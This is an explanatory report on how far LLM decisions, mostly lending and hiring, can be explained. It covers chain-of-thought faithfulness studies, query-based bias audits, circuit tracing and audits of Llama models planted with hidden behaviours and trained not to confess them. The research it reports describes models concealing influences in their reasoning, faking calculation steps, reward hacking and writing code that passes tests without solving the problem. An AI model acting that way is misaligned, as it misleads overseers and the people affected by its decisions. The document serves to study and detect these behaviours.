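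The edit requires the weights, or a vendor willing to run it, because the software has to read and overwrite activations while the model runs. Karvonen and Marks could therefore apply it only to the four open-weight models. For the commercial models, they could measure the gaps but not test the mechanism. Access to internals helped less with predicting which models would become biased. They looked for sparse features (patterns in the activations that often match a recognisable concept) related to race or gender. They found a suggestive correlation in a few models, but could not consistently predict which instructions would fail.

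### How often a chain of thought is faithful

Many researchers treat a chain of thought as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues against this. About a quarter of the papers it surveyed presented the chain of thought as a way to make a model interpretable. Among those on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

To test that assumption, researchers usually plant a cue in the prompt, like the career-break note in the loan example. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, using cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues swayed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning did not mention them. Those models had not gone through the later kind of training that rewards long reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two models that had. According to Young, when a cue had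 influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint. For a given question, every hint pointed to the same wrong answer. One kind claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and another that it came from a stolen answer key. Whenever a model switched to the hinted answer, Young checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

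This happened 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of cases according to Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4. A second method searched for keywords and referred unclear cases to a panel of three LLMs. It put the figure at 83%. For some models the choice of method mattered far more:

| Model | Faithful according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Faithful according to keywords and panel |
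|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models by one method and first by the other, partly because the methods define acknowledgement differently. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint to reach its answer, while the keyword search counted any mention of the hint. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 75% is nearly double the one Chen and colleagues reported. Young attributes that gap to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

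By the main judge's count, the reasoning acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79% of cases but the supposed earlier answer in only 36%. A model's number of active weights predicted very little about how faithful its reasoning was. Publishing a model's training data and code did not guarantee faithful reasoning. The two fully open models, both from the OLMo family, scored 81% and 57%. All these rates are for open-weight models, so they may not hold for a closed model that a bank rents.

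A refused applicant would normally see the final answer but not the reasoning before it. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model had followed it. The words appeared in both texts in 32% of cases, only in the reasoning in 55%, and in neither in 12%. For GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93% of the reasoning texts and in none of the final answers.

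Keywords are a crude measure because the list includes ordinary words such as "source" and "pattern". A short answer also leaves out most of the reasoning, whether or not the omitted part is embarrassing. Even so, the result gives a lender good reason to ask its vendor for the full reasoning text. The text would reveal influences missing from the reply, and reading it doesn't require access to the weights.

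### When a task needs the reasoning

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be useful even though not everything in it should be taken at face value. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, prefers to see the chain of thought as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning. On this view, the text is useful if it contains enough information to catch the behaviour a developer is worried about, even if it doesn't record every influence on the answer.

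The argument is strongest for tasks that a model can't do without writing out intermediate steps, because a reader can then check those steps. Dhoot tested this with 11 models from six families in a replication posted on the forum LessWrong. The models often followed simple hints without acknowledging them. When using a hint required computation, they followed it without acknowledgement at close to the baseline rate. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes related tests, in which models that needed a chain of thought to perform well struggled to hide their behaviour from a monitor reading it. The paper also predicts that developers could eventually train a model to hide information in its reasoning.

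A model can screen a CV without writing out its reasoning. The models in Karvonen and Marks's study could answer yes or no without any, as could the LLM in the loan example, which gave its verdict first. A name or a career break can therefore influence the answer without this showing in the text. The ten-step investigation of suspicious transactions that Hsu proposed for banks is more likely to require written reasoning, because later steps depend on what earlier ones found. Written reasoning can also be unfaithful when no hints have been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) identified answers to ordinary questions in which the reasoning relied on an unstated and clearly illogical shortcut.

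### Finding unstated biases with queries

An employer that can't rely on the reasoning could test for bias by changing names, but this would find only the biases it thought to look for. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search and needs only to query the model under test. An LLM reads 30 applications and suggests details that might affect the decision, such as an applicant's religion or how formally they write. For each detail, an LLM rewrites many applications in two versions, one that emphasises the detail and one that removes or reverses it. The model under test decides on both versions, and another LLM checks its reasoning wherever the two decisions differ. A detail counts as an unstated bias if it has a statistically significant effect on the decisions and the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where they differ.

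The statistical test, which Karvonen and Marks also used, considers only the pairs with different decisions. Let $b$ be the number of applications approved only with the detail, $c$ the number approved only without it, and $n$ the number of pairs. Then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Suppose 2,500 pairs produce 220 changes in one direction and 130 in the other. The gap is 3.6 percentage points and $\chi^2$ is about 23. If the detail had no effect, a value above 3.84 would occur about one time in 20. The researchers set a higher threshold than 3.84 because they tested many details at once.

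This method can't explain a single refusal. If chance is equally likely to change a decision in either direction, about 130 of the 220 changes are also due to chance, and nobody can tell which ones. To find out whether the detail mattered to one applicant, the lender would have to submit both versions of that person's application many times, as the American bank did.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In the loan task, which used 2,500 synthetic applications, five models favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 points without disclosing it. Three favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, by up to 4.8 points, and two favoured a formal tone. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, the debt-to-income ratio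 was an insurmountable problem in one reply, while in the other the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. The reasoning cited religion in only 12% of the cases where religion changed the decision.

A refusal letter based on such reasoning could tell an applicant to reduce their debt without mentioning that writing a more formal letter might have helped. The bank's validators might miss the effect of formality too. In the American bank's test of a single application, chance could move each gap by about 6 points, so an effect of 3 or 4 points would not stand out. A validator could detect it by testing hundreds or thousands of applications, which an applicant doesn't have.

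To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to apply a bias and either hide or state it in its reasoning. The method found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and always got their direction right. It also correctly excluded all 40 stated biases. But it can find only biases that the first LLM suggests, and rewriting one detail sometimes changes others. A quality check discarded 42% of the suggested details for this reason, and some flawed ones may have passed. The researchers stress that an unstated factor may be legitimate.

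Their definition of a "stated" factor includes any factor that the reasoning mentions only to dismiss. Grok 4.1 Fast often dismissed factors this way in the loan task, noting an applicant's background and calling it "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The method then removes the factor from its list of unstated biases, even if it did affect the decision. A model can therefore look transparent because its reasoning contains false assurances, much like the assurances about race that some law school applicants received in LLM-written letters.

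### Explanations that readers prefer

The lender could instead train the model to explain its decisions better. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) present LEXMA, a method for training an LLM to decide mortgage applications and explain the decisions to both loan officers and applicants. They applied it to Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, using American mortgage records from 2024.

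LEXMA makes the model write its reasoning first, then an explanation, then the decision. The model first learns from examples written by GPT-5. It then produces several complete responses to each application, and training makes the responses with correct decisions more likely, where "correct" means matching the real lender's decision. A final stage trains a separate set of weights for messages to applicants, rewarding a reading level no higher than eighth grade and a high density of polite phrases such as "thank you".

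The trained model matched the lenders' decisions in 84.5% of cases when writing for loan officers, up from 62.7% before training. A conventional ensemble of decision trees reached 88%. Three experienced loan professionals preferred the trained model's explanations to the original model's in 24 of 30 comparisons. Members of the public chose the trained model's messages in 418 of 536 comparisons and rated them more trustworthy, at 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.7.

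These preferences are partly about the decisions. The two messages in a pair could reach different verdicts, and the trained model was right more often. The professionals' largest change in rating was for whether the decision suited the application. Members of the public were asked which message they would rather receive, and they may often have picked the one that gave them a mortgage. Based on the reported error rates and the 75% of applications that lenders approved, the original model would have approved about 58% of applications and the trained one about 87%.

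The same calculation casts doubt on a central aim of the design, to change the tone for applicants without changing the decision. Cheng and colleagues report that accuracy on the applicant version fell only slightly in the final stage, from 84.0% to 82.5%. But the approval rate rose from about 74% to 87%, and the share of actual refusals that the model matched fell from about 70% to 40%. Training the model to be polite seems to have made it less likely to refuse applications. A loan officer and an applicant could therefore receive explanations of opposite decisions on the same file.

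The ratings measure how plausible and useful the explanations are, not how faithful. Cheng and colleagues argue that their design ties the explanation to the decision, because the model writes the explanation first and the reward for a correct decision applies to both. The explanation can therefore influence the decision, but the model still has the whole application in its input when it decides, so it can use a fact that the explanation omits.

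A lender could test for this with queries, as the American bank did, by removing a fact that the explanation doesn't mention. If it runs the model itself, as Cheng and colleagues did, it could also swap in a different explanation before the model writes its decision and see whether the decision changes.

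## Tracing one answer through a model's internals

Karvonen and Marks showed that race and sex had influenced hiring decisions by editing the model's activations, but they had to suspect those causes first. Circuit tracing, a method from Anthropic, starts from an output and works back to what produced it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) described the technique, and a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. In one of the tasks traced, the model added 36 and 59 and correctly answered 95. It then described a method that did not match the computation the researchers had found.

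### From neurons to features

Each layer of an LLM has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, for example from "36" to the equals sign, where the model has to produce the answer. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes the information at each token. An MLP is made up of neurons, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs a number that depends on the total.

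A typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. This makes a refusal harder to explain than if one neuron responded to debt and another to career breaks. Suppose a model had two neurons and three concepts to represent. It could use the first neuron alone for debt, the second alone for poetry, and both together for tides. As long as debt and poetry rarely appear in the same text, the values of the two neurons together identify the concept. But someone who watched only the first neuron could not tell debt from tides.

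To separate the concepts, researchers train another network to rewrite the activations as a combination of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder does this at one point in the model: it converts the activations into a long list of features, mostly zeros, and tries to rebuild the same activations from the list. A transcoder reads the activations that enter an MLP and tries to produce what the MLP would output. It can therefore stand in for part of the computation, which is why Ameisen and colleagues chose it. In their version, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

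$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\bigr), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$, and $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ is the list of feature values. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The second formula adds up the contributions of all features up to layer $\ell$ to give $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$, an estimate of the MLP's real output $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$. Training reduces the squared difference between the estimate and the real output, and penalises active features. Without the penalty, the transcoder could use thousands of features for every token, and the result would be no easier to read than the neurons.

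The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active on each token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, where zero would be a perfect match. The features are learned without labels, so the researchers label each one after reading the passages that activate it most strongly and looking at which output tokens it promotes.

### Building and testing the graph

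Replacing every MLP with transcoder features gives a "replacement model" that only roughly matches the original. For a small 18-layer test model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of a varied set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected copy for each prompt they study. They add "error nodes", which supply whatever the features failed to reconstruct, and fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. These corrections guarantee that the copy's output on that prompt exactly matches the original's, so the match is not evidence that the copy works in the same way.

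An attribution graph maps the copy's computation. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likeliest output tokens. An edge from node $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection. Because attention is fixed, the edges into a feature add up to its total input, $h_t$. Suppose a feature for "the sum ends in 5" receives 2.4 from one feature, 0.5 from another and 0.6 from error nodes. Its total input is 3.5, and 17% of that comes from something nobody can interpret.

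Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Software estimates how much each node influences the output, directly or through other nodes, and removes the weakest. With the default settings, the pruned graph keeps a tenth of its nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. The researchers then group related features by hand and draw a diagram with a few boxes. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

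The graph describes the copy, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or activate a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph contains a group of features for Texas. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

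They settled their labels and groupings before running such tests, so they couldn't adjust the explanation to fit the results. However, they usually tried each change over several ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect, which made the tests more likely to show an effect than if they had fixed one range in advance.

### How the model added 36 and 59

There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so Ameisen and colleagues could run all of them and record exactly when each feature was active. For 36 + 59, the graph contained separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size:

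| Path | Features for the inputs | Feature that combines them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit | One number ends in 6, the other in 9 | "Ends in 6" plus "ends in 9" | The sum ends in 5 |
| Size | One number is near 36, the other near 60 | "Near 36" plus "near 60" | The sum is near 92 |

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. (The researchers also describe a path of intermediate precision.) The features in the third column work like entries in a lookup table. The model seems to have memorised the last digit that follows from each pair of digits.

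Suppressing the feature for "ends in 6" weakened the whole last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact. The model answered 98, as expected if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, though the same reasoning predicts 92, so the diagram does not fully explain the calculation. Suppressing the features for approximate size weakened the size path but had little effect on the last digit.

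Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. That method is correct, but it only partly describes what the model did. The model does combine the 6 and the 9 to find the last digit, but the graph shows no carry from the ones to the tens. The tests also suggest that there was no carry, since the estimate of size persisted when the researchers disrupted the last digit.

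The researchers attribute the mismatch to training. In their account, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but it learned to add through weight adjustments that nobody designed. They did not test this explanation, but it would apply equally to credit decisions, which models have also read many human explanations of.

Ameisen and colleagues found similar connections among features across the full set of two-digit additions, and they cite Nikankin and colleagues, who had concluded that language models add by combining rules of thumb. The feature for 6 plus 9 also appeared in text that wasn't presented as arithmetic. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960, the model had to predict the year of publication. It combined 36 with 1959 to get 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6 plus 9 feature with the one for 9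 plus 9, the prediction became 1998.

The researchers needed the model's internals to find out how it adds, because carrying and estimating both lead to 95. They needed them less in another of the paper's examples, where they asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand as 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as though it had calculated it. In the graph, the 0.8 came from dividing the suggested answer by 5. The researchers also varied the suggested answer, and the written reasoning consistently ended at whatever they had suggested. Anyone with query-only access could have run that second test and concluded that the calculation was fake, but they could not have learned from it how the model arrived at its false step.

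### What the graph misses

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from those successes, and even in these cases they believe they have described only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Some of the missing computation is in the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed and does not explain. When the model was asked whether the Second World War ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865, the graph traced its answer, "B", to the option labelled B, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. If a prompt asks a model to choose between "approve" and "decline", the graph could omit the reason for the choice in the same way. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addressed this gap, one of the method's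 most serious, by explaining attention patterns through features and including them in the graph.

Error nodes can also hide the reason for an output. In one test, a user asked in scrambled capitals for malicious software, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace the cause of the refusal. Badly scanned loan documents might create the same problem.

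The graph also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. If the note about the career break suppressed a feature for steady employment, that feature would not appear. Researchers can look for such features by comparing two prompts, one of which activates them. For the loan, they would run the application with and without the note, as the American bank did to draft its third notice.

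Making a graph easier to read can make it less faithful. On a prompt about countries and their capitals, a transcoder limited to single layers produced a chain of seven steps, all about Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merged these steps into features at the first layer and hid a pattern in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly reinforced each other. If the original model relies on that reinforcement, the simpler graph is inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues found that their graphs predicted the effects of a change reasonably well a few layers later, but much worse many layers later.

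The labels depend on human judgment. Addition is the easiest case for checking them, but the researchers still made many mistakes when they had only examples of text to go by. They thought the feature for 6 plus 9 meant only that a number ended in 5, and found the error by testing all 10,000 sums. There is no similar list of every way to describe a career break, so an explanation of a refused loan could contain a wrong label, such as "unreliable", without anyone noticing.

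Reading a graph is slow. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained reader can spot key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting further tests. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), estimates a few hours for prompts of only tens of words, and a loan file with bank statements could run to thousands of words.

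### Tracing open-weight models

In May 2025 Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, software that applies the method to popular open-weight models. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), users can explore the resulting graphs on a website hosted by Neuronpedia. The software computes a graph, lets users label it, and lets them set features to chosen values to see how the output changes. A bank that ran a supported model could therefore trace one of its own refusals and test the result.

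The software needs transcoders already trained for the model being studied. Ameisen and colleagues warn that training cross-layer transcoders can be costly, although one set can be reused for any number of prompts. A lender that chose a model without transcoders would have to pay to train them or find someone else who would. If it trained a supported model further on its own lending records, it would need to check that the existing transcoders still matched the model.

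Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have replicated and extended the work, and Neuronpedia has published the results. Open weights have let people outside Anthropic use and examine the method, though Anthropic staff also took part. Repeating the method on an open model tests the technique but does not directly check what Anthropic reported about Haiku.

### Representations a model can put into words

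A newer technique avoids much of the labelling. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activations that correspond to words a model is ready to produce, even if it doesn't produce them in the current reply. They call their tool the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measured how a tiny change in the activations would alter the model's final activations at that token and later ones. Averaging this over 1,000 prompts gave a single matrix per layer, $J_{\ell}$. To read an activation $\mathbf{h}_{\ell}$, they compute

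$$\text{lens}(\mathbf{h}_{\ell}) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_{\ell}\,\mathbf{h}_{\ell})\bigr)$$

The matrix $W_U$ is the model's final scoring step, "norm" rescales the activations, and softmax is the probability formula given earlier. The result is a ranked list of words. Once the matrices exist, a reading is quick to compute and requires no trained transcoder.

When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 rose to the top of the list at successive depths, followed by the answer, 49. The prompt in another test was a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the list, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the spider component of the activations with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, similar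 swaps produced the predicted answer in 70% of cases for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and in 54% for Haiku 4.5.

These word-like components accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues argue that models rely on them to report information and to reason with it flexibly, while much routine processing does not use them. In tests on Spanish passages, they replaced Sonnet 4.5's component for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language a passage was in, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue it. The same held across eight passages in various languages.

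This experiment separates a model's account from its processing more directly than the addition example does, because the researchers changed what the model reported about the text while leaving its handling of the text largely unaffected. It also suggests why asking a model about its own method can fail. The answer may draw on a small part of the activations that the original computation did not use. Applying this explanation to 36 + 59 is a guess, and the swaps worked poorly for small numbers written as words.

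A list of words has drawbacks as an explanation for a refusal. The basic lens can name only concepts that have a single token, so "career break" might appear as two separate words or not at all. A list containing "career", "gap" and "debt" would not show how the model connected them, or which one counted against the applicant. Some readings make no sense to the researchers, who also cannot predict which tasks will rely on the components the lens reads. If the model had learned to mark applicants down automatically for career breaks, the lens could miss it. Readings for open-weight models are available on Neuronpedia, so a lender can try the technique without depending on Anthropic.

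### What a trace would give the applicant and the examiner

A successful trace of the hypothetical refusal might lead from the note about the career break to features for unstable employment, and from there to "decline". The bank's queries had already shown that removing the note made refusal much less likely, and the trace would add the unstable-employment step between the note and the refusal.

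That step could help the applicant if it revealed a misunderstanding. For example, if the note described caring for a parent but the path ran through features for being dismissed from a job, she could correct the record. Otherwise she would gain little, since neither Regulation B nor the GDPR requires a step-by-step account. Someone would have to summarize the graph in a sentence or two, and the bank would still need to run altered applications through the model to tell her what difference would have changed the decision.

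The intermediate step is more useful to an examiner. If most applicants with career breaks are women, it matters whether the note affected the answer by suggesting a shorter work history or by suggesting that the applicant was a mother. Removing the note removes both suggestions, so separating them through queries would require carefully rewritten notes. A graph with a path through features for motherhood would give the examiner a specific suspicion to test, but the absence of such a path would offer little reassurance. Lindsey and colleagues warn of a "very significant likelihood" that their method would miss computation that matters for safety.

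Tracing also can't supply the reasons for every refusal letter. Regulation B requires accurate reasons in each letter, but if the success rate of one in four carried over to loan files, a bank that traced 100 refusals would get a usable account of about 25. The bank could more realistically trace a few puzzling decisions and then query the model to check whether the suspected cause affects other applicants.

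Only Anthropic could do even that for Haiku, because the method requires the model's weights, which Anthropic has not published. Outsiders can browse Anthropic's published graphs, but they can't make a new one for a refused loan. A bank that rented Haiku would have to ask Anthropic for the trace, and the examiner would have to accept the vendor's choice of prompts, groupings and labels, or negotiate enough access to check them. In the addition example, Anthropic reported a result that made its own model's explanations look unreliable, but a vendor asked to explain a disputed refusal would have more reason to prefer a favourable reading. With a supported open-weight model, the examiner could compute and label the same graph without the vendor's help.

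## Auditing models with planted flaws

If a trace and a set of queries point to different causes for a refused loan, there is no known correct answer to check them against. Researchers can create one by planting a flaw in a model. They can then ask auditors who don't know what the flaw is to find it, and count how often they succeed with each level of access. These audits test a model's general behaviour, so they matter more to a bank's validators and supervisors than to an applicant.

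### One hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues turned this idea into a game. They trained an LLM to pursue an objective based on reward hacking, then trained it to conceal that objective. Developers often train a model with an automatic scorer that rates its replies, and a reward-hacking model exploits the scorer's mistakes to earn high ratings for replies that people don't want. Four teams of researchers with different levels of access investigated the LLM, and three found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench*.

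Four teams are too few to show how much access contributed. Auditors vary in skill, and a team can't repeat a game once it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) dealt with both problems by replacing the human teams with AI agents, which are LLMs that work over many steps and choose which tools to use. These agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which read its internals. In one published example, an agent used an interpretability tool and suspected from the output that a model recommended bottled water too often, then tested this and confirmed it.

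A single agent won the game 13% of the time, and often lost because it fixated on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and then pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training texts by meaning, were key to winning. Someone who can only query the model has neither, so this is good evidence that access helped in this game.

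But the results come from only one model, and Anthropic had also used the game to develop the agents, so the findings may not carry over to other models. The same project suggests that queries can reveal a lot. Another agent, which worked by holding hundreds of conversations with a model, found seven of ten behaviours planted in other test models, although a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

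### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

To compare tools on more than one model, Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours and planted each in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in almost any conversation. Others depend on context. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. These context-dependent behaviours resemble the lender's problem, since a model that marks down career breaks would seem normal until an application mentioned one.

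Half of the models learned their behaviour from transcripts of conversations in which an assistant displayed it. The other half learned it from 40,000 documents per behaviour, which described an invented AI model behaving that way. Many models then admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to admit it. The weaker form of this training used examples of replies without admissions, and the stronger form also penalised admissions. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in a March 2026 summary that, before this further training, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and models trained on transcripts on about 9%. After the stronger training, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

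The auditor was also an LLM, Claude Haiku 4.5. In every run, it could write the target model's background instructions, send it messages and hold long conversations with it. In all but the baseline runs, it also had one extra set of tools. After writing 25,000 tokens, the auditor had to offer ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another LLM judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set. Wrong guesses carried no penalty, so the success rates are better for comparing tools than for predicting how a real audit would go.

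### The investigator's tools

Three query-only tools make the target write something other than an ordinary reply. The investigator can choose the first words of the reply (prefilling), have the target write the user's next message (user sampling), or give it raw text to continue outside any conversation (text completion). Marks and colleagues used user sampling and text completion in the earlier game. Sheshadri and colleagues also built an automated version of each tool, in which a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts and the investigator receives all the results.

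The internal tools require the weights. A steering vector is a direction like those that Karvonen and Marks neutralised, but steering pushes the activations further along it:

$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{honest}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{dishonest}}, \qquad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_{\text{honest}}$ and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{dishonest}}$ are the activations at one layer for an honest and a dishonest reply to the same prompt, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The software adds the vector at every token, which should make the model more honest. The researchers derived a second vector by comparing neutral prompts with prompts that tend to draw out confessions.

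The logit lens applies the model's final scoring step to activations from an earlier layer, which shows what word the model would favour if it stopped there. It works like the Jacobian lens but lacks the matrix that accounts for the later layers. An activation oracle is another LLM, trained to take a model's activations as input and describe them in ordinary language. The last internal tool gave a list of features from a sparse autoencoder.

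The investigator could steer the target on any prompt. The other three internal tools gave readings only from 50 general prompts the researchers had fixed in advance. This put them at a disadvantage on behaviours that depend on context, because a model may not represent its opinion of AI regulation while answering a general question about itself. The investigator could give the automated query tools hints about what to try.

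### What each tool was worth

With chat alone, the investigator found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three simple query-only tools made almost no difference, with rates of 34.5% to 35.0%. Automating them raised the rate to 58.0% for text completion, 53.2% for user sampling and 51.6% for prefilling. No internal tool did as well overall, and their usefulness depended on how the researchers had trained the target.

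| How the target learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average of the five internal tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 6.7 points better (46.9% against 40.2%) |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| Transcripts | Weaker | About the same |
| Transcripts | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

Activation oracles and the confession-based steering vector were the best internal tools. On the models in the first row, each beat chat alone for eight of the 14 behaviours. The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder helped little on any type of model. Steering towards honesty lowered the investigator's success rate to 22.3% across all models.

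The best query-only tool, automated text completion, also depended heavily on how the models were trained. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the models trained on transcripts. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that continuing raw text matches the format in which the document-trained groups learned their behaviour. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own flaw may continue a prompt with another such document.

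A lender's model is unlikely to have been trained on such documents. If it marks down applicants for career breaks, it more likely learned to do so from examples of decisions, so the models trained on transcripts are the better comparison. On those with the stronger training against confession, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone. Neither kind of access, then, helped the investigator much with the hardest targets.

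The results were uneven. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when users raised specific laws. In the version trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the investigator found this in one of 16 runs using chat alone. The sparse autoencoder raised that to eight by listing features for AI governance and regulation, which gave the investigator topics to ask about. Activation oracles raised it to 14, but automated prefilling and text completion, which don't read the model's internals, each reached 15.

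The other example is the model that praised Anthropic's researchers. None of the internal tools helped the investigator find this behavior. With automated user sampling, the investigator found it in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on transcripts. Both versions had the weaker training against confession. When the model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. An auditor could try the same on a lending model by having it write loan applications and looking for details that recur.

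The tools that did best don't use weights, but they require more control over the model than many customers have. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the basic chat tools as similar to what most LLM services offer. Text completion and user sampling work outside the usual chat format, so a vendor that rents a model to a bank may not allow them. A bank that runs an open-weight model can use both, so access to weights could help an auditor even if they never examine the model's activations.

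### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked, without using the investigator, whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that produced good evidence did not make the investigator more successful. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The investigator often underused its tools. It never called simple text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. When it could set the first words of the target's reply, it often chose words the target would probably have written anyway. The automated versions of these tools did this work for the investigator, which largely explains why they performed so much better than the simple versions.

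Some tools also distracted the investigator. Under honesty steering, target models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. In another set of runs, it received summaries of conversations from Petri, a tool that probes models for bad behaviour. It then questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and its overall success rate fell to 30.9%.

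Finally, recognising evidence for a known answer is easier than working out the answer. One model, given programming problems it couldn't solve, wrote code that produced the expected test results and presented it as a full solution. The sparse autoencoder features included some about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which were a useful clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. The investigator also misread evidence gathered without internal tools. Petri's summaries accurately described one model's growing enthusiasm, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

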